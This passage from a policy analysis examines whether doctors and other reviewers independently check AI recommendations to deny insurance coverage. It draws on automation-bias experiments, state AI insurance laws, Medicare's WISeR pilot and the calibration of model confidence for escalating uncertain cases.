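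A change in preferences could be automation bias or something closer to obedience. The doctors worked in the insurer's own clinics, and a generous doctor might reasonably take a message from the insurer's system as a hint about what the insurer wanted. Some of the response could also be justified trust, because a diagnosis that colleagues rarely cover is less likely to qualify. Separating these explanations would have required deliberately showing pop-ups that were wrong for known patients, which ACHS did not do. The study shows that one sentence on a screen can change coverage decisions, but not how many of those changes were mistakes.

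The paper is a working draft from February 2022, and its text and tables are inconsistent in places. For example, the text gives the fall from 35% to 32.2% as 8 percentage points, but it is 2.8 points, or 8 per cent. No later version seems to have appeared, and Atal's June 2025 CV (Atal, 2025) does not list the study under publications or working papers. One of the other authors was a full-time ACHS employee until 2021.

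### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

Experiments with planted errors avoid the problem with the Chilean committee, because the researchers know the right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, which means they misrated more than half of those mammograms.

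Language models give advice in fluent paragraphs, which may be harder to dismiss than a number. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

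| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three physicians scored the reasoning in each answer without knowing which group had written it. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

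Both rows average over all six cases, so they understate the effect of the wrong advice, which appeared in only three. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the 14.4-point gap in the leading diagnosis came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 29 points. The physicians would then have reached the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That estimate includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

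The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Good advice may well have improved their answers on the sound cases. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on delays in US food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A tool can raise average accuracy and still lead people into mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

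Seeing contrary evidence doesn't always stop reviewers from trusting an AI. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, published in July 2026. Doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. In one experiment, the drug worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the other, patients recovered equally often without the drug, but the doctors still believed it worked. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study. The disease was invented, so their medical knowledge could hardly help them, and Viñas's team expects a weaker effect in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. Still, the finding is a problem for any insurer that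 denies rubber-stamping on the grounds that its doctors open the file. A doctor who reads the therapist's notes after seeing "criteria not met" may interpret ambiguous progress as recovery.

### Warnings, accuracy cues and silence

Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes may not be enough to keep them from being misled. Physicians in the study by Qazi and colleagues had spent 20 hours learning about such mistakes and were still misled, although the study had no untrained group and so can't show how much the training helped. General warnings probably fall short because they apply equally to every case and don't tell the reviewer which recommendations to distrust.

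*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests two cues meant to reduce automation bias in physicians working with ChatGPT-5.1. One sets their expectations of the model's accuracy at the outset, and the other is a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The registration, updated in March 2026, lists a planned enrolment of 50 physicians and reports no effect sizes. Because the trial treats the two cues as a single intervention, even a large benefit would not show which one produced it. The difference matters to an insurer because the general cue requires only an audit of the tool's past accuracy, while the case-specific signal requires a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A signal that wrongly showed high confidence in a mistaken denial could do more harm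 than having no signal.

The software can also withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to work with either an ordinary AI or one that sometimes abstained. Abstaining reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something that is present. They may have taken an abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. In coverage review, reviewers are often looking for evidence that a patient qualifies, so a nurse who made the same inference would wrongly deny care. When the software abstains, the screen would have to show clearly that it has not reached a conclusion.

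Effort also affects whether reviewers correct an AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI in general. An insurer can discourage corrections without changing the model. If a medical director can accept a proposed denial with one click but must write a paragraph to approve the stay, some wrong denials will go out because the director is tired at the end of the day.

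### Child welfare staff who overrode bad scores

Human reviewers sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes, and the best evidence comes from a software fault in a child welfare tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children would be harmed or removed from home. Staff used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

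For more than a year, the tool computed some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zero for a family that did have a history. The county disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff saw, using 11,802 sets of calls and decisions up to December 2017.

The staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators later opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the staff had noticed real danger. Families who should have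 had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated when the screen showed a far lower score as when it showed the correct one.

Hotline workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Some families in the second group may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% is not an error rate. The difference is still worrying for insurance. Hotline workers raise a score that is too low when they notice a danger, which they are trained to do. Rejecting a mandatory label requires overriding the system and getting a supervisor to agree, which is closer to the position of a reviewer who wants to overturn "criteria not met".

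De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the staff did well, though they could not vary the conditions to test their explanation. The workers could open the original records, where the family history was correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave them only a number, with no summary that they might have relied on instead of the records. A nurse hired this year to read AI-written summaries of faxed notes may have none of these advantages.

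### Veterans' claims and the machine-made summary

In December 2021, the benefits office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs began using software to collect blood pressure readings and medications for veterans seeking a higher disability rating for hypertension. Staff received the results on a summary sheet, with a note that the software didn't search every source and that they had to check the rest themselves.

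In *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA OIG, 2023), the department's inspector general examined 60 of these claims and found faults in 28 of the summary sheets. One sheet included a reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. The inspectors found faults in 11 of the 30 sheets in the first sample and 17 of the 30 in the second, which was taken after the office had revised the software. An internal quality check had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient.

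The staff got 16 of the 60 decisions wrong. VA OIG traced these errors primarily to instructions from the automation office, rather than to the summaries. The instructions departed from the department's own manual, for instance on how to work out a veteran's usual blood pressure. Staff who followed them were obeying their employer, so better software would not have changed their decisions.

At least one claim looks like an error of omission. A veteran had three readings on the same day, only one of which was high enough for a higher rating. The summary sheet listed two, including the high one, and the reviewer seems to have relied on those two and granted the increase, despite the note on the sheet. This mistake favoured the claimant, but in a nursing-facility case the missing item could just as easily be the therapist's note that the patient fell twice last week. Without a comparison group,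 a single file also can't show whether the summary anchored the reviewer or whether nobody would have searched for the third reading even without it.

### How well the evidence transfers to coverage decisions

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias in US insurance reviewers. The evidence about them is limited to lawsuits, leaked records and concerns, so any estimate of r has to come from studies of people in other jobs.

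When the recommendation was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still gave the right answer in about 20% of cases, very experienced radiologists in 46%, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study in perhaps 62%. By the earlier arithmetic, all three groups would correct enough wrongful denials to justify the cost of review if requests had a 5% chance of meeting the rules. At a 1% chance, reviewers would have to correct half of the wrongful denials, and neither group of radiologists would do so. Human review can therefore be worthwhile despite strong automation bias, but the bias makes it a poor safeguard against rare mistakes.

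Some differences suggest that insurance reviewers would do better than this. Researchers planted errors in 30% of the mammograms and half of the written cases, and chose errors that could fool people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias also depends on who takes part. Nine of the studies it collected found evidence of bias, but many of these used online workers or tasks unlike the participants' own jobs, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no evidence of bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Medical directors are experts at a familiar task, and the Allegheny staff show that such people can resist a bad score.

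Other differences suggest the opposite, and they seem more important. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had an average of twelve and a half minutes for a short written case. An insurance reviewer may have hundreds of pages and much less time, and the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna are too short for any judgement. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier research in which automation bias grew as the machine's answer became more complicated to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of dropped correct judgements stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were worse. Mello and colleagues also note that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical expertise. Insurers can also save money when their reviewers accept a wrong denial, and no participant in the vignette trials had an employer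 with that incentive.

Coverage decisions also lack the known correct answers that these trials depend on. A written case has one correct diagnosis, but doctors can differ widely on whether a patient could manage safely at home, even without software. Cabral and Dillender's *Doctor Discretion in Medical Evaluations* studied US workers' compensation claims in which injured workers were randomly assigned a doctor, and found wide variation between doctors that affected the workers' later outcomes. If two careful doctors would have disagreed about the hip patient without the software, a reviewer who sides with it hasn't clearly made a mistake. The recommendation could still tilt thousands of such cases towards denial, and a study that counted only clear errors would miss that effect.

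An insurer could run the missing experiment on a few hundred closed cases on which independent doctors had agreed, plus some on which they had split. Reviewers would decide these cases at their normal pace, each with a randomly chosen recommendation to approve, a recommendation to deny, or none. The insurer could then estimate r from the cases where the doctors agreed and the tilt from those where they split. In the meantime, even simple records would help, such as how long reviewers spend on the files they end up denying. Insurers have not disclosed these times, which the Stanford researchers quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* most want to know.

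## What makes a human review independent

A human review is independent of the software if the reviewer can reach a different decision on the evidence and issue it. The trials of automation bias suggest that a doctor's signature alone doesn't guarantee this. Five conditions make independence more likely, and without any one of them, certain mistakes by the software would get past the reviewer.

### Five conditions

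The reviewer needs the full file, because even an excellent doctor who distrusts software can't weigh a fact that an AI-written summary left out. She also needs the coverage criteria themselves so she can check the rule that the patient has supposedly failed to meet.

A reviewer needs enough time to read the whole file. If her employer expects 12 decisions an hour, she has 1.2 seconds for each page of a 250-page file. She will probably read only the pages that the software's summary cites, so the software in effect determines what she reads, even though she has access to the whole file.

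The reviewer needs relevant expertise. A doctor who has never worked in rehabilitation can confirm that the notes record "walks 20 metres with a frame", but she may not know whether someone who walks that far can get to the toilet alone at night. She then has little basis for disagreeing with the software about what the fact means. The news site Common Dreams cites an American Medical Association survey in which only 16% of doctors who had taken part in peer-to-peer calls said that the insurer's "peer" was often or always qualified. Doctors arguing for their own patients are not neutral judges, but 16% is still low.

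A human reviewer must be able to overrule the software without being penalized. If every override counts against her in her next evaluation, she may sign a denial even when she sees that the recommendation is wrong. A bonus for each approval would also undermine her independence, because her pay would influence her decision more than the file.

Finally, the reviewer should form her own view before she sees the software's recommendation. If the screen opens with "criteria not met", some reviewers will still disagree, but they will correct fewer mistakes than if they had judged the case first. A reviewer with no access to the file may correct none. Seeing the recommendation first is also the hardest failure to prove, because a reviewer can't report an influence she didn't notice.

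A reviewer who has all of this can still be wrong. Independence only makes her less likely to be wrong about the same patients as the software.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

In Medicare Advantage, a suitable professional must review any medical necessity denial, and the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. Under CMS guidance, which MACPAC summarises, a prediction alone can't justify a denial, and insurers may not use AI to shift the coverage criteria over time. However, Mello and colleagues point out that the federal rules don't require insurers to have a process to ensure they meet these standards.

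Seven states passed their own laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, adding to earlier ones in California, Texas and elsewhere, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary from a company that runs conferences for health insurers.

The California and Washington laws are the most detailed about what the reviewer must look at. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may do that, after reviewing and considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) repeats this duty almost word for word but limits software less strictly, saying only that it must not be the "sole means" of denying care.

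A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to deny coverage without human oversight, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) requires a human review in which a "clinical peer participates" and forbids software to "supersede the judgment" of that peer, but it doesn't specify how much the peer has to do. The law is looser than some summaries suggest. RISE, for example, describes it as requiring a licensed provider to review and approve a denial.

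Alabama and Iowa focus on the reviewer's competence. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires a professional who is competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's clinical issues. This wording implies that the reviewer will see the recommendation. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) requires a physician in the same or a similar specialty to decide requests made by physicians, and to sign a statement of the specific reasons for any denial. It requires only the doctor who hears an appeal to consider the patient's medical records. Iowa's reviewer rules apply to requests made from January 1, 2027, although legal summaries give July 2026 as the effective date for the law as a whole.

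| Condition | Where the rules demand it |
|---|---|
| Full file | California and Washington list what the reviewer must consider. Medicare Advantage and Alabama tie the insurer's decision to the patient's records. Iowa requires a look at the records on appeal |
| Enough time | Nowhere |
| Relevant expertise | Everywhere in some form, most strictly in Iowa |
| Power to overrule without penalty | Partly in Georgia and Utah, but neither review clause protects the reviewer's job or pay |
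| A view formed first | Nowhere |

The lack of a minimum review time matters more because the same legislation sets short deadlines. In Washington, an insurer has three days to decide a standard electronic request that contains the necessary information. Patients benefit from quick answers, but the law allows an insurer to meet the deadline either by hiring more reviewers or by spending less time on each file.

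Which tools a law covers also depends on its definitions. California's law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Alabama defines AI as a system that can improve with experience without much human oversight, so its AI requirements probably wouldn't apply to a fixed list of codes like the one Cigna used.

Read literally, California's ban on software *delaying* care might apply to a cautious system that automatically puts a request on hold because a record is missing. A court would probably not treat asking for a missing scan as an unlawful delay, but to be safe, an insurer could have a staff member confirm each hold.

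### Whether the laws would catch a reviewer who always agrees

Imagine two doctors who have each agreed with the software's last 500 recommendations to deny. Dr Reed signs without opening the files, while Dr Shah reads every file for ten minutes before agreeing.

Dr Reed may not be in breach of a "sole basis" rule such as Iowa's. The insurer can argue that each denial had two bases, the software's recommendation and a doctor's approval, and the rule sets no minimum for the doctor's contribution. Requiring the doctor to sign specific reasons would help a little, although a language model could draft them. Dr Reed is plainly in breach of the rules in California and Washington, which require the reviewer to review and consider the patient's clinical history, because Dr Reed approved the denials without opening it.

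Utah's law seems to go further. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan of the law firm Holland & Knight write in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) that it requires judgement "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations". If that were the rule, Utah would come close to requiring reviewers to form their own view before seeing the software's recommendation.

But those words aren't in the statute. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires that the person who makes a medical necessity denial "exercises independent medical judgment" and "does not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The clause doesn't mention AI. *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), a National Law Review comparison of state laws, interprets "any other source" as including AI, which is surely right. Even so,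 "does not rely solely" repeats the sole-basis test, but applies it to the reviewer instead of the decision.

Whatever Utah adds must therefore come from "independent medical judgment", which the statute doesn't define. A sponsor of the bill, writing in Deseret News (2026), contrasted this with "automated screening or unchecked recommendations". That suggests a doctor may see the AI's recommendation as long as she checks it. The statute also appears not to require independent judgment from a reviewer who consults a specialist, presumably so that a generalist can defer to someone who knows the condition better.

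Dr Reed would break Utah's rule under any sensible reading. Dr Shah probably wouldn't break any of these laws, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether Dr Shah's judgement is independent. Testing whether Dr Shah catches planted errors, or comparing Dr Shah's decisions with those of doctors who hadn't seen the recommendations, could show this, but none of the review clauses requires either. Georgia's ban on superseding the peer's judgement doesn't help when the peer always agrees, because there is no conflicting judgement to supersede.

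Enforcement is also weak, most clearly in Alabama, where an insurer can satisfy the main requirements with an attestation based on "reasonable reliance upon internal policies, procedures, and third-party vendors". It could sign this without finding out how Dr Reed works. The state's insurance department can still investigate, and it can fine an insurer up to $5,000 for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. That maximum is a quarter of the $20,000 assumed earlier for one wrongful denial. The department can also suspend the insurer's licence, which is a more serious threat, but regulators are usually reluctant to do so.

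California requires a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. This is a modest but practical check on whether reviewers read the files. If one reviewer's name is on 500 letters, some callers will ask about details that only someone who had read the file would know.

### Patients whom the state laws don't reach

The state laws would do little for the hip patient, because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. Many people with insurance through work are in a similar position, because most belong to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims and usually hires an insurer to process them. KFF explains that the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance laws and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review.

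ERISA requires plans to give every claim a "full and fair" review, but federal regulators haven't yet explained what that means when software takes part. It also requires employers to act in members' interests and monitor the companies they hire. According to KFF, courts have rarely applied that duty to health plans, and members who sued their employers over it have so far failed. The Department of Labor's case against UMR shows that the government can act against bulk denials, though one settlement leaves the meaning of "full and fair" open.

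Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, has proposed that states get round ERISA by regulating the software as a product, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates risky medical devices. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards. Because these duties fall on the vendor and not on the employer's plan, a court might treat them like ordinary product-safety law, which ERISA doesn't displace. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews the proposal favourably.

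Oliva concedes that courts could decide otherwise, but argues that the law would still cover Medicare Advantage and many other plans. This looks optimistic for Medicare Advantage. In the nH Predict case, Judge Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced claims under three states' statutes, and an insurer would surely raise the same defence against a state algorithm law.

In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial. No equivalent rule exists for fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state runs the programme itself and pays providers directly. States that automate their fee-for-service reviews told MACPAC that clinicians still review denials, but MACPAC couldn't confirm that this happens in every state.

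In June 2026 MACPAC recommended two changes. Recommendation 2.1 would have CMS issue guidance that software alone may not make an adverse determination in Medicaid managed care, and that each denial must rest on the individual patient's needs. Recommendation 2.2 would change the regulations to extend the requirement for a qualified human to fee-for-service programmes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that neither would affect direct federal spending on Medicaid.

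These would be useful minimum standards, but they wouldn't make reviews independent. Recommendation 2.1 would require an expert to "review and authorize" denials "proposed by automated systems", which allows the expert to start from the software's conclusion. Elsewhere in its report, MACPAC warns that the way a system presents a request can bias reviewers towards agreement.

#### The insurers' pledge

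In June 2025 the largest insurers, which together cover nearly eight in ten Americans, voluntarily pledged that medical professionals would review all clinical denials. NAIRO (2026), the trade association for organisations that carry out independent reviews, calls the pledge part of a "federal floor", but it is a weak safeguard because nobody can enforce it.

Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* describes a later industry survey in which every insurer that responded agreed that it did not use AI "without clinician or practitioner review" to deny requests on clinical grounds. An insurer could have agreed even if its reviewers approved the AI's recommended denials without judging the cases independently.

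#### Federal moves against state AI laws

The state rules may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that restricts state regulation of AI and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. In a later framework, the administration urged Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for people on low incomes, argues that an executive order can't override a state law by itself, though the threat of a federal lawsuit may make states more cautious.

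Congress has not enacted the framework, and the order hasn't stopped states from legislating. All seven laws that RISE lists for 2026 came after the order, and Washington's passed both chambers with no votes against it. KFF considers it unclear how far the federal government could override state consumer protections in this area, partly because the framework would preserve general consumer protection laws.

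Utah's review clause may be the most likely to survive a legal challenge. A rule that a doctor must exercise independent judgement is hard to describe as an AI law, since it would apply equally to a recommendation from a nurse or a spreadsheet. The parts of California's and Washington's rules that name AI are easier to challenge, although a court could strike down the limits on software and leave in place the reviewer's duty to read the record.

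### Review without the software's verdict

The stricter version of approve-or-refer that Mello and colleagues recommend would protect the reviewer's judgement more simply. It would withhold both the AI-written summary and any recommendation to deny, so she would have to form her own view. But it wouldn't give her more time. If an insurer removed the summary but kept the quota of 12 decisions an hour, her reviews could get worse.

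#### Cost

Mello and colleagues accept that their proposal would save insurers less time. As a rough estimate of the cost, suppose software had approved 85% of the 52.8 million Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, leaving 7.9 million for humans to review. If reading the file without a summary added $100 to each review (an invented figure), the added cost would be about $790 million, or $24 per member for the year.

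If a wrongful denial costs $20,000, the extra work would pay for itself by preventing one for every 200 requests referred. That rate seems plausible given how often reviewers in the experiments followed wrong advice, but nobody has measured it in coverage review.

#### Lost information

Hiding the software's output also hides whatever it got right. Here the recommendation and the summary need separate treatment, although the proposal removes both.

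When a patient qualifies for coverage, a recommendation to deny her request is wrong, so hiding it from the reviewer is unlikely to hurt her. Showing it mainly helps the insurer refuse requests that don't qualify. If a wrongful denial costs $20,000 and a wrongful approval costs $2,000, then, ignoring any time saved, showing the recommendation is worthwhile only if it prevents at least ten wrongful approvals for every wrongful denial it causes.

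A summary can help a patient who qualifies, for example by leading the reviewer to a therapist's note on page 212 that she would otherwise have missed. NAIRO would let AI prepare a "first-pass synthesis" of the records as long as a human makes the final decision. Its members stand to gain from faster reviews, but missed pages are a real concern. One compromise would be an index that lists every page mentioning falls, stairs or help at home and draws no conclusion. An index can leave things out too, but a reviewer is less likely to mistake it for an assessment of the patient.

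#### The reviewer's own mistakes

A doctor who works without the software has nothing to catch her errors, and insurers' existing reviews are far from perfect. Undark cites a 2022 memorandum by the health department's inspector general, which found that more than one in ten Medicare Advantage denials were for requests that apparently met the coverage rules. The finding doesn't separate human errors from software errors, but it gives no reason to assume that a human reading alone would be reliable.

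An insurer could instead show her the software's output after she has recorded a decision. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings took no longer over the task. They were more independent of the AI, agreeing with it less often both when it was wrong and when it was right.

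Judging first doesn't fully prevent automation bias. The pathology experts described earlier also judged first, and when the AI's estimate changed their minds, they lost slightly more correct judgements than they gained.

The insurer could allow for this by treating a change of mind toward approval differently from one toward denial. If a doctor has decided to deny and the software then points to evidence for approval, she could approve on her own. If she has decided to approve and the software then gives her second thoughts, a colleague who hasn't seen its output would decide. Qualifying patients would still benefit from the extra check, and a wrong recommendation could no longer undo an approval by itself. This would lead to some additional wrongful approvals and take a second doctor's time in the disputed cases. When a wrongful approval could injure the patient, the colleague should decide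 in both situations.

### Whether human review makes bad tools respectable

Some critics think requiring human review can do harm. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look safe and helps agencies justify using it. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the front-line worker who missed the mistake. Before an agency adopts an algorithm with human oversight, Green would make it show that the algorithm suits the task and that there is evidence the planned oversight works.

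The argument applies well to insurance. When a patient complains that software denied her care, the insurer can produce a doctor's signature, which largely answers the complaint under most of the state laws. If the doctor had only a few seconds and a misleading summary to work from, she takes the blame for a process that someone else designed.

Green's premise is too pessimistic for some reviewers. The radiologists and physicians in the automation bias experiments still answered correctly in a substantial share of the cases with wrong advice, and the Allegheny hotline staff did better. Dropping the requirement for a human would leave the software in place and let insurers issue the same denials without a doctor. Green's argument about the burden of proof is more useful. An insurer could have to show that its reviewers catch most planted errors before it may attach recommendations to the requests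 it refers. Oliva's product law would validate the insurer's algorithm rather than its reviewers, and an algorithm that passes could still mislead a hurried doctor.

The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly think tank, wants to ban AI tools from denying claims. According to Common Dreams, it also wants independent third parties to decide authorizations, and it would require a physician to examine the patient in person before refusing care.

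How much the ban would change depends on what counts as denying. If it covers only the final decision, California already has such a ban, and software there can still recommend denials. If it also covers recommendations and summaries, it would make Mello and colleagues' proposal law. The great advantage of a broad ban is that nobody would need to measure how far each reviewer resists the software. But it would be difficult to enforce, because insurers could still use software to choose which requests a human sees, and the reviewer can infer something from that choice.

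Even if a ban kept a doctor from ever seeing the AI's recommendation, she would still work for a company that saves money when she denies care. Having third parties decide addresses this problem. Examining patients in person would give reviewers better evidence than any file, but with 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in a year, it would be realistic only for the most serious cases.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

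The federal government is now testing how well clinician sign-off works, though it may not intend to. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, brought AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in January 2026. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, which the administration chose because it considers them prone to fraud or misuse.

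According to NAIRO, the AI may flag a request, but a qualified clinician must "affirm" the result before the vendor issues a denial. This rule meets the expertise condition and gives a human formal power over the outcome. However, the word "affirm" suggests that the clinician starts from the software's conclusion. The rule also doesn't by itself guarantee that the clinician has enough time or sees the full file.

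The vendors' pay is the larger worry. Undark reports that they earn a share of what CMS calls "averted expenditures", which could include money saved by refusing care. Suppose a vendor keeps a hypothetical 10% of the cost of a $2,000 procedure. It earns $200 when a refusal stands and nothing when the clinician approves the request. A clinician who approves ten software-flagged requests in a day then costs the vendor $2,000. If she works for the vendor, she knows which decisions her employer prefers, even without a written target.

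The early reports mostly concern delay. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who gets a spinal injection every three months for back pain. In February he drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City, where he learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection, which brought his total driving time to ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

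Curry got his injection, so the rule that a clinician must sign denials never protected him. It doesn't help patients whose requests are only delayed, or whose clinics didn't know they needed one. Part of Curry's trouble also came from the new requirement to request approval, and might have happened without AI.

Undark adds that investigations by several news organisations suggest the pilot caused some delays and denials in all six states during its first months. These individual cases can't show how often WISeR wrongly refuses care or whether its clinicians correct the software.

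Federal health officials defend the pilot by saying that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, and CMS says it will "ensure timely and appropriate Medicare payment." That is a reasonable aim, especially for a treatment that may not help the patient, but it doesn't address the complaint about waiting or justify paying a vendor more when its clinicians approve less.

In July 2026 Senate Republicans blocked a Democratic attempt to end the pilot, which is due to run until December 2031. Without ending the pilot, CMS could remove much of the pressure on the clinicians by paying vendors the same fee for each review, whether they approve or refuse the request.

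## Whether AI systems can tell when they are unsure

Escalating uncertain requests works only if the software can recognise them. A system that reports high confidence in every recommendation will never refer a case because of doubt, and a reviewer will see the same high confidence on its correct and incorrect recommendations to deny.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a system gives an answer and a confidence level for each of 1,000 requests, and independent doctors then work out the right answers. The figures are invented.

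| System's answer | Stated confidence | Requests | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 95% | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Deny | 95% | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| Approve | 70% | 200 | 152 | 76% |
| Deny | 70% | 100 | 58 | 58% |

The system is badly overconfident about denials, but its slight underconfidence about approvals offsets this, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. It got 665 (95%) of its 700 answers at 95% confidence right, and 210 (70%) of its 300 answers at 70% confidence. Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Here it is zero for all requests together and 12 points for denials alone.

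Real figures could easily hide the same problem. Insurers approve most requests, so a calibration figure for all of them would mostly describe approvals.

Calibration also doesn't measure what an insurer gains by referring doubtful cases. If the system answers all 1,000 requests, it makes 125 mistakes, an error rate of 12.5%. If it answers only at 95% confidence and refers the rest, it decides 70% of the requests and gets 5% of those wrong. An insurer can plot each system's error rate against the share of requests it decides, and use the curves to compare two systems that would leave reviewers the same amount of work.

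The 5% error rate combines two different rates. At 95% confidence, 18 of the 600 approvals (3%) and 17 of the 100 denials (17%) are wrong. In the earlier cost example, the acceptable rate was about one wrong denial in 200. An insurer could also correctly report that the system wrongly denied only 2.8% of the qualifying patients whose cases it decided (17 of 599). But a reviewer looking at a recommendation to deny needs the 17%, because it measures how often such recommendations are wrong.

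Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 50% and perfect ones 100%. The invented system gets 74%.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small models that anyone can download. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Expected calibration error ranged from 10 to 54 points, and AUROC from 48% to 77%. Escalating cases below the best confidence cutoff the researchers found changed none of the models' decisions.

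Software can instead run the same request through a model several times and treat differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. If ten runs on the hip patient's file produce six approvals and four pends, a human should look at it. This catches mistakes that vary from run to run, but not a misreading of the therapist's note that the model repeats every time.

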